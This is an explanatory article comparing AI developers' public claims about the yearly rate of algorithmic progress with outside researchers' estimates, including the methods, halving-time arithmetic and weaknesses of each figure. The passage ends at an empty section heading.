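# Algorithmic progress in AI: developers' claims compared with outside estimates

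## What does it mean to say that AI algorithms improve several-fold a year?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If training a model of a certain quality took a trillion trillion arithmetic operations last year, and training an equally good one takes a third as many this year, algorithms have improved threefold. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to their progress: compute (the hardware and the calculations it performs), algorithmic advances, and data.

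Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, have said publicly how fast their methods improve. Outside researchers estimate the same rate from published information. Figures range from about 1.3× to about 60× a year, partly because people use one name for different measurements.

### Training compute and the shifting curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the approximation that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion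 tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

Counting operations keeps chip prices out of the measure, which can make a large difference. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) give an example from image recognition, where entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training a network to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold over four years. The dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and better FLOP utilization, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% cuts the bill by a third without changing the number of operations.

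The usual count of compute covers only the final training run of one model. It leaves out failed experiments and, if a larger model generated some of the training text, the compute used to train that larger model.

Models become more capable fairly predictably as they are trained with more compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrated this with round numbers in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. On a graph where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies spending by ten, these results lie on a rising straight line.

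If someone finds a method that gets the same results for half the money, Amodei calls it a 2× compute multiplier. A score of 40% now costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million, so the whole line slides to the left. The same money also buys a higher score, since $10 million now does what $20 million did before, which on Amodei's numbers is about 46% of the tasks. Developers mostly choose the better model. Amodei writes that companies put the savings back into training smarter models, so their spending goes up.

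Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the same relationship using training compute instead of dollars, which removes the effect of hardware prices. It adds that a parallel shift of the line is a simplification, since some innovations also make the line steeper and so save more compute at larger scales. If innovations do not interfere with each other, their multipliers can be multiplied, so a 2× gain and a 1.5× gain make a 3× gain. Hernandez and Brown warn that in practice gains can combine in ways that are hard to predict.

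The estimated rate of improvement depends on how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, on a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many later estimates use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, or an average over several benchmarks. A method can save a lot of compute by one measure and almost none by another. If developers tune their models to a popular benchmark, the compute needed to reach a given score falls even if the models get no better at other work.

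### Yearly multipliers and halving times

Two measures of the rate of algorithmic progress are common. The yearly multiplier is the factor by which the compute required for a given capability falls each year. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP today will take 3 × 10²³ in a year and 1 × 10²³ in two years. The halving time is how long the required compute takes to fall by half. At 4× a year, it is six months, because two halvings make a factor of four.

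Converting between them takes one line of algebra. If the yearly multiplier is m, then after t months the required compute is the starting amount divided by m^(t/12). Setting that divisor equal to 2 and solving for t gives:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly multiplier of 2^(12/h).

| Yearly multiplier | Halving time (months) | Total fall over three years |
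|---|---|---|
| 1.68× | 16 | 4.7× |
| 3× | 7.6 | 27× |
| 4× | 6 | 64× |
| 10× | 3.6 | 1,000× |
| 60× | 2 | 216,000× |

The last column is there because these rates compound. The halving times for 3× and 4× a year are less than two months apart, but after three years the faster rate has reduced compute by a factor more than twice as large. Over the same period, the factors for 4× and 60× a year come to differ more than 3,000-fold.

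A total fall over several years can be converted to a halving time in the same way. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold fall over seven years, which they describe as a halving every 16 months, the same as the first row of the table. These figures are averages, and progress may be uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone contributed almost two years' worth of progress at the average rate.

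### Effective compute

Better methods and bigger computers both raise capability. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the actual training compute by the efficiency gained since some base year. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and trains its successor with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If methods improved 3× a year in between, the efficiency gain is 9×, and the successor's effective compute is 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 terms. A team using only 2024 methods would need that much actual compute to match it.

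Hernandez and Brown allow this imaginary team more compute, more parameters, enough extra data to train them, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while efficiency improved 25-fold, and multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call that part of their paper more speculative than the rest, which is reasonable because nobody in 2012 tried to scale the old methods up that far, so nobody knows what would have happened.

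Yearly rates multiply in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth of about 1.5× a year in computation per dollar, growth of 2.5× a year in spending on hardware, and gains in algorithmic efficiency to get what it calls a conservative figure of 10× a year for effective compute. The rate of algorithmic progress attracts so much attention mainly because forecasters multiply it by the other rates, so an error in it changes the forecast by the same factor.

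*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of how regulators might use such measures, points out that effective compute must be stated relative to a reference model and a performance metric, for instance "four times the effective compute of GPT-4, as judged by its error in predicting text". The multiple could be different if the same new model were judged by mathematics problems. It can also depend on how the testers prompt the model, because letting it write out its reasoning before it answers can raise its score without any change to its training.

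### What goes into the number

Four choices about what to count account for many of the differences between published rates.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend partly on what counts as "algorithmic". Core algorithmic progress comes from the model's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and the training recipe. The broad sense includes every change other than more compute, including better data and later-stage training. Here, "algorithmic progress" has the broad sense unless preceded by "core". *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also uses the broad sense and counts distillation, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for the broad sense because much of the gain may come from data.

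OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on web pages that people had linked to from Reddit. Nanochat, a recent small model trained on carefully selected educational text, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at a tiny fraction of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that sorts the sources of improvement into five groups, attributes a large part of the saving to the better text. Someone measuring broad progress would include that part, but someone measuring core progress would have to retrain one of the models on the other's data to see how much of the saving remained.

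Estimates also depend on which stage of training they cover. In pre-training, the first and traditionally by far the larger stage, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Ho and colleagues stated that they measured only pre-training. Their metric, perplexity, would have missed most post-training gains anyway, since those show up when a model solves problems and hardly at all when it predicts Wikipedia articles.

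Benchmark scores reflect both pre-training and post-training, but public compute figures often cover only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, combines benchmark scores with pre-training compute figures. This mismatch causes little error if post-training takes less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, which the post assumes for most of the models it covers. For a model with heavy post-training, it makes the methods look more efficient than they are. Amodei noted in 2025 that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and a rate of progress measured in such a period may not last.

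Estimates can also differ in whose progress they measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain that lets the most advanced developers reach new capabilities. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because researchers can use release dates, test scores and compute estimates for existing models. To measure frontier progress, they must estimate what a team using old methods could achieve with far more compute. They do this by training a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolating the curve.

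Catch-up should be faster because followers know that the capability can be reached, often know roughly how, and can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing. This last method, called distillation, helps followers far more than it helps the leader because, as Epoch AI notes, it lowers the compute needed for an existing level of capability without giving access to a higher one.

Hernandez and Brown argue that a catch-up rate can also understate progress at the frontier. It is measured only from when a capability first appears, so it misses the savings that made the capability possible. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any earlier program. Scaling up an earlier game-playing method to that level, they suggest, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Comparing AlphaGo with later programs that used less compute would not reveal that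 saving. A catch-up rate can therefore be higher or lower than the frontier rate.

Finally, some widely quoted rates concern the price of using a finished model, which is only indirectly connected to training. A smaller model is cheaper both to train and to run, so the two costs often fall together. But the price of use also depends on chip prices, the seller's profit margin and how much text the model writes per answer. If the price per token halves and the newer model writes three times as many tokens, the answer costs 50% more.

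Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these other influences. They tracked the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score, which accounts for the number of tokens used. They then considered only open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to cost. Finally, they divided by the fall in hardware prices. These adjustments reduced the price decline from 5× to 10× a year to about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithms. That figure applies only to inference, the computation done when a model is used.

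Inference compute, which is used to run finished models, is the right thing to measure for some questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a future in which AI systems do AI research, where inference compute is what matters. But inference compute cannot simply stand in for training compute, because developers can trade one for the other. A model that reasons at length before answering may match one that took far more compute to train, and will look very efficient to anyone who counts only training compute.

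Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score also misses some progress, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in a note on measuring ability. Besides doing the same things for less money, newer models reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price, so those scores have no earlier cost for comparison.

So a developer and an outsider can honestly report different rates for the same year. Suppose a company finds an architecture that halves the compute it needs, halves it again by cleaning up its data, and improves post-training by another factor of 1.5. The company can report 6×. An outsider who measures core progress in pre-training would get 2×, and one who measures how much less compute rivals need to match last year's best model, when they can learn from its outputs, might get 20×.

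## What have frontier developers claimed about the rate?

Since 2020, people at frontier AI companies have put the yearly rate of improvement at between 1.68× and 40×. The low figure, from 2020, is for the compute needed to train an image classifier, and the high one is for the price of using a finished language model, so both could be right. Most of the other figures appeared as a sentence or two in an essay, interview or policy document, with little or no data.

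### OpenAI's 2020 study of image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown published the 1.68× figure in May 2020, while they were at OpenAI. Using mostly public code, they trained newer networks until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the photographs. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the training set and by the number of passes.

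The 44-fold saving behind the 1.68× rate came from EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design that needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

The 44× gain depends heavily on some details of the method. The learning rate sets how far each training step adjusts the network, and the original training recipes cut it suddenly at fixed points. Replacing those cuts with a smooth decline often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4, although the networks ended up about as accurate as before. AlexNet had also trained for longer than it needed to, having already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30× (about 1.6× a year) instead of 44×.

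The study found faster rates for other tasks. According to *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, the transformer beat a three-year-older system at English-to-French translation with 61× less training compute, a reduction of 3.9× a year. The compute needed fell 8× in one year for the board game Go and 5× in two or three months for the video game Dota 2. Hernandez and Brown treat the two game results separately because each came from a single research group over a short period.

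"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" describes 44× as probably an underestimate. The figure ignores savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of each chip, as well as the progress that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible. On the other hand, it also ignores the compute used in the automated search that produced the EfficientNet design.

The designs are public, so anyone can repeat this measurement, but outsiders cannot reproduce the training figures that developers have given since. However, the measurement covers image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, so it is weak evidence about language models today.

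### Amodei's guess of 4× a year

The best-known figure from an insider is in Amodei's essay of 29 January 2025. He says his team produced the 1.68× estimate in 2020, when he was still at OpenAI, and he thinks the rate has probably risen a good deal since, writing, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year." He gives no data or method. He links to "another estimate" without stating its author or number in that sentence. Epoch AI sees his figure as support for its own view that the rate is several-fold a year.

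It is unclear whether Amodei's 4× measures the yearly fall in training compute or in the dollar cost of training. He remarks that the 1.68× figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". By efficiency he seems to mean running a model better on the same chips, and by hardware he means new generations of chips, which he says shift the curve in the same way as better methods. If his 4× includes both, it measures cost, and the fall in training compute is smaller. His other wording also suggests that he means cost. Later in the essay he writes of the "cost curve", and in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he described roughly a "4x cost decrease per year". If computation per dollar grows by 1.5× a year, the rate that *From AGI to ASI* uses, about 2.7× is left for everything else.

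Amodei used the rate of 4× a year to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a very low reported training cost, was ordinary progress. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. At that rate, an equally good model should cost 2.8 to 4 times less to train by then (he gives 3 to 4). He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a training cost 8 times lower would have been on trend.

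DeepSeek reported about $6 million for its training run, and Amodei put Sonnet's cost at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost about 5 times as much, a smaller gap than the trend predicts, which fits his claim that DeepSeek was no breakthrough. But this is weak evidence for the 4× rate, because both the quality gap and Sonnet's cost are his own rough figures. At 3× a year, the expected saving would be about 6×, which fits at least as well.

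Amodei treats reinforcement learning separately in the essay, as a change of paradigm, which happens when developers begin to scale up a new kind of training. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled up pre-training. In 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to teach models to write out their reasoning, and scores in mathematics and coding rose sharply. Companies were still spending little on this stage, so anyone with a strong pre-trained model could add it cheaply. Amodei thinks DeepSeek did this when it turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1. An estimate based on benchmark scores would include the gains from reinforcement learning, so it could be well above 4× without contradicting him.

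### Which discoveries would add up to 4×?

Amodei describes the yearly rate as the combined effect of many separate discoveries. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, with small ones (about 1.2×) turning up frequently, medium ones (about 2×) sometimes, and very large ones (about 10×) once in a while. He does not say how many of each turn up in a year, but four small ones and one medium one would give about 4× (1.2⁴ × 2 ≈ 4.1).

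| Discoveries in one year | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|
| Four of 1.2× and one of 2× | 4.1× |
| Two of 2× | 4.0× |
| Eight of 1.2× | 4.3× |
| Twelve of 1.2× | 8.9× |
| Twelve of 1.2× and two of 2× | 36× |
| One of 10× | 10× |

So a company could reach 4× a year through small improvements alone if it found one every six or seven weeks. A single 10× discovery equals 20 months of progress at that rate. One every three years would contribute about 2.2× a year on average, and three or four small improvements a year would supply the rest.

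The lower rows are harder to reconcile with Amodei's description. A company that "regularly discovers many" multipliers might well find a small one each month and a couple of medium ones each year. If their gains all multiplied in full, its methods would improve by 36× a year. The discoveries may be rarer than his wording suggests, or they may overlap, as when a better optimizer saves less because the training data is already clean. Some may also work in small experiments but fade in large training runs. The essay gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

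### Anthropic's 3× a year for post-training

Three months before the essay, Anthropic had published a different breakdown. It is in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a document that sets out what safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. The footnote estimates how fast effective compute grew between about 2018 and May 2024 by multiplying three yearly rates:

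4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

The footnote links to Epoch AI's research for the growth in compute and the 2.8× for algorithms. Only the 3× for post-training is Anthropic's own figure, and Anthropic calls it an "informal estimate" and gives no source. In the body of the policy, Anthropic writes that it does not yet have a metric for how much such improvements add, so it schedules new safety tests after six months' worth of them. The improvements it means there include better prompting and agent scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If the 3× also covers those, part of it does not come from training.

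Multiplying 2.8× by 3× gives 8.4× a year for everything other than more compute, about twice Amodei's figure. Differences in what was measured may partly explain the gap. Amodei was guessing at the current rate, while the policy gives an average over six years. He also left reinforcement learning for reasoning out of his 4×, and the policy's figure may include gains from prompting that he would not count. Still, a twofold difference between the chief executive's figure and the company's formal policy within three months suggests that neither number was very precise.

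Anthropic used the informal 35× estimate to define "dramatic acceleration" in AI research, a threshold that would require stronger security. A model would cross it if effective compute grew, or Anthropic projected that it would grow, by two years' worth of average progress in one year. That is 35², or about 1,200×, which the policy rounds to 1,000×. Squaring the rate magnifies any error in the post-training figure. If the true post-training rate were 2× instead of 3×, the threshold would fall to about 550×.

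Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept all three rates and the threshold. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3×. He also relied on published outside estimates, including Epoch AI's, and noted that the companies do not release their internal data. His 3× and Anthropic's 2.8× for algorithms are therefore not independent confirmation of the outside estimates by insiders.

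### OpenAI's figures for the price of use

OpenAI's leaders have mostly talked about the cost of using models. In his essay *Three Observations* (9 February 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". He supported this with one example, a fall of about 150× in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

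That example is a 150-fold fall over about 16 months, or 43× a year, which is much steeper than the rule it is meant to illustrate. A fall of that size fits OpenAI's list prices for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, much better than those for GPT-4o. Amodei's comparison also starts from GPT-4 and ends at almost the same time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost about 10 times less to use. That works out at 6.3× a year for a better model. The rate therefore depends heavily on which two models are compared.

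Altman repeated the claim in stronger form at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, quotes him as saying that for five years OpenAI had made each unit of intelligence cheaper "by more than a factor of 10 each year", which compounds to a fall of more than 100,000×. Altman did not define a unit of intelligence, so nobody can check the number.

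The figure rose again in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a policy statement dated 6 November. It estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen 40× per year, calling this "a reasonable estimate over the last few years". OpenAI gave no data and did not say where the number came from, though it is close to the 43× implied by Altman's example in February.

These figures cover overlapping periods. "More than a factor of 10" is compatible with 40×, but prices falling at those two rates would differ 64-fold after three years.

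The most extreme figure comes from a single test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. Aigazine, a small news site, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% at $200 per puzzle, while GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% at about 67 cents, roughly 300 times less. Altman called a 300× improvement in one year "nuts" and said that he had consistently underestimated how quickly the price of intelligence falls. Others can at least check the comparison, since it gives a named benchmark, scores and costs. But the newer model scored slightly lower, and the older one was an early demonstration that used an unusually large amount of computation per puzzle. Prices for older capabilities may fall much more slowly.

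None of these numbers is a rate of algorithmic progress, since chip costs and profit margins also affect prices. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, a factor of 5. Announcing the cut in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, also described two recent engineering gains, a 20% cut in the cost of serving models and a rise of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. Even if the two gains do not overlap, together they account for a factor of only about 1.4. The rest could have come from earlier efficiency gains, cheaper hardware or a lower margin, and Friar does not say how much each contributed.

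The same post describes an improvement made without changing the model. OpenAI improved how the surrounding software keeps earlier reasoning and manages what the model has in view. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a public set of interactive puzzles, then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote one-sixth as many tokens. Anyone tracking the cost of a given score would record this as a large improvement.

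### Claims about training in 2026

Meta made the most specific recent claim about training. When it released Muse Spark in April 2026, it said the model could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). Meta attributed the saving to nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data curation, so it counts as algorithmic progress in the broad sense.

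The yearly rate depends on the period used. Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier, so a tenfold saving between the two releases is 10× a year. Measured over the nine months of work instead, it is 22× a year. Meta also compared the new model only with its own previous one. If Maverick used more compute than the best models of its time needed for the same results, part of the tenfold gain is Meta catching up with its rivals. The gain may also be a poor guide to an ordinary year, because it is a single jump from one company that had just rebuilt its methods from scratch.

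Developers have also begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports internal data showing that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor in the research organization. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably will not keep up with such measures, and it does not convert them into a yearly efficiency gain.

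### The claims side by side

The table groups the claims by what they measure. Only the 2020 study came with both data and a full method for estimating how fast training efficiency improved.

| Who and when | Claim | Data offered |
|---|---|---|
| **Training efficiency** | | |
| Hernandez and Brown (OpenAI), May 2020 | 1.68× a year for image classifiers | Yes, with full method |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | About 3× a year | Other people's estimates |
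| Anthropic, October 2024 | 2.8× a year for algorithms | Link to Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 3× a year for post-training | None |
| Amodei, January 2025 | "maybe ~4x/year", possibly including hardware | None |
| Meta, April 2026, in Fortune | More than 10× less compute than its previous model | One ratio |
| **Price of use** | | |
| Altman, February 2025, in *Three Observations* | About 10× a year | One price comparison |
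| Altman, July 2025, in Lichtenberg | More than 10× a year for five years | None |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | 40× a year | None |
| Altman on GPT-5.1, in Aigazine | 300× in one year on one benchmark | Scores and costs for two models |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 80% price cut on one model; no yearly rate | List prices |
| **Speed of research** | | |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday; no yearly rate | Internal usage data |

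## What do outside researchers estimate, and by what methods?

Outside researchers estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by anywhere from about 3× to 60× a year, with wide margins of error. They work from each model's release date, test score, and training compute. Many developers keep the compute secret, so outsiders often have to estimate it.

Outside researchers mainly use two methods. One is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and time, and to estimate the rate of progress from the time term. The other is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute that has been used to reach it. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, calls the first "fancy statistics" and the second "lines on a graph".

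### The 2024 estimate of 3× a year

Most later work starts from the rate of about 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. They needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and had all four for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023.

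They fitted this equation to the data:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b·t)

L is the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The term with N is the error that remains because the model is too small, and the term with D is the error from too little training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these errors shrink as the model and its training set grow. All of this comes from earlier work on scaling. The two factors with e are new and represent better methods, which shrink both errors a little every year even if N and D stay the same.

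The halving time follows from the fitted values. As methods improve, a developer can reach the same error with less text and fewer parameters. The text needed halves every (β/b) × ln 2 years, and the number of parameters needed halves every (α/a) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the two reductions multiply. If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the text every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

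The study found a halving every 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. Anthropic's figure of 2.8× a year for algorithms corresponds to a halving every 8 months.

The central figure hardly depends on the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months. But their 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, so the data are compatible with very different rates.

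One reason is that compute and methods improved together. If every new model is both larger and better designed, it is hard to tell from the data which change lowered the loss. The equation also can't separate better text from better use of the same text, so the estimate includes gains from both. Extending the yearly rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 implies a total compute saving of 22,000×, but the largest savings that Ho and colleagues could observe directly were below 10,000×. They warn against concluding that a tiny model could now match a huge old one.

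### An interval that grew

The preprint gave this estimate a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. Anson Ho's 2026 survey of estimates for Epoch AI repeats the 1.5× to 64× range but labels it a 95% interval. He attributes the wider interval to updated data and says the central estimate did not change.

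Many people who quote the figure give the old interval or no interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2× to 6× a year, which matches the range in the preprint.

The estimate is best treated as a historical benchmark. It describes pre-training up to 2023, before reasoning models existed.

### Newer fits: 6× and 3.5× a year

Later studies mostly used benchmarks instead of perplexity. The best models soon score close to 100% on a benchmark, so no single benchmark can measure progress over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. The paper came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, with financial support from DeepMind, so it is not entirely outside research, though the data came from Epoch AI's own collection.

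The scale assigns each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and this overlap makes it possible to place old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on the same scale. GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

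The paper then relates capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed only in compute. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data for every model size. The average k was 0.168.

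With k known, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, would have had the same effect, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. It was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Changing k alone in the last step gives 4.4× and 12×, but b also has to be recalculated, which widens the gap. The paper's central estimates for the three families run from 4× to 20× a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1× to 50×. The researchers found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to drop it.

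They also estimated k from all models at once, which gave 2.7× a year for the most capable models and 3.5× for the most efficient ones. They expect these figures to be too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and this approach counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. When they instead fitted compute and release date together by ordinary least squares, they got 20× a year. Their central estimates therefore ranged from 2.7× to 20×, on largely the same data, depending on how they divided the gains between compute and time.

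*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures a model's performance by its time horizon, METR's term for how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3× a year.

In simplified form, the paper's calculation starts with families of models that share the same methods, in which ten times more compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times longer. At that rate, a 3.3× longer horizon takes about 14× more effective compute. If developers increased training compute by about 4× a year, better methods must account for the remaining 3.4×. The full calculation gives 3.5×, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×.

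This estimate includes post-training, and the ability to complete longer tasks matters more in practice than lower perplexity. But the exchange rate comes from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and Llama 3.1 is the one that looked odd in the benchmark study. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying the rate to other models. The estimate's close match with the 2024 figure is less reassuring than it looks, because its interval reaches 37× and is also consistent with most of the other estimates.

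### Lines on a graph: 16× to 60× a year

The highest estimates come from tracking the least compute any model has used to reach a fixed score. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks.

For each line, Scher picks a score on the index, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that took less training compute than every earlier model on the list. He plots their compute against their release dates, on an axis where each step is a factor of ten, and fits a straight line. For a score of 30, he kept five of 31 models, and the line fell by 1.22 steps a year. The compute needed for that score therefore fell about 17× a year (10^1.22 ≈ 17).

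The first of those five models came out in December 2024 and the last in September 2025, less than nine months later. The line falls about 7× over that period, and the rest of the 17× is extrapolation.

Scher drew lines for twelve scores, and the median rate was 16× a year. He also averaged the slopes using weights he chose by judgment, and got 57×, which he rounds to 60×. That average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, where the compute needed fell at a rate of 30,000× a year. Leaving that line out and keeping his other weights lowers the average to about 25×. The median is a better summary of data like these, and Scher's overall guess for the next year, 20× with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, is much closer to the median than to the 60× in his title.

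He checked the result on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times less, which is a rate of 11^(12/7.5), or about 46× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, which offset part of the saving in training compute.

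Comparing models released close together can produce absurd annual rates of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Both the *Rosetta Stone* paper and Ho's 2026 survey use this pair as a warning.

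The fivefold improvement in that month reflects differences in the two companies' methods and in how much compute they chose to spend, rather than an invention made that month. OpenAI may have had its more efficient methods for some time. A longer trend line can mislead in the same way if its first model used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. Scher's line for a score of 45 begins with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less compute. Removing Grok 3 does not fix the problem, because the slope is still above 3,000× a year.

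The *Rosetta Stone* paper also applied the same method to ten overlapping ranges of capability and got rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. Its authors trusted this less than their main result and put it in an appendix. Scher objects that the appendix used more models than the main analysis, whose key number depended on twelve. He has a point, but more models help only if their compute figures are right. A line through record-setters is especially sensitive to errors, because a model whose compute is underestimated by a factor of ten is likely to become a record-setter and pull the line down. Scher found and corrected several such errors after early versions of his analysis gave rates near 200×.

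His lines measure catch-up progress, including distillation, so they should show faster progress than an estimate for the frontier. Newer models may also do better on the index because developers have tuned them to its benchmarks. The *Rosetta Stone* paper checked for this by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with ones they don't. Models appeared more capable on the advertised ones by the equivalent of only two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

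### What if some developers have better methods than others?

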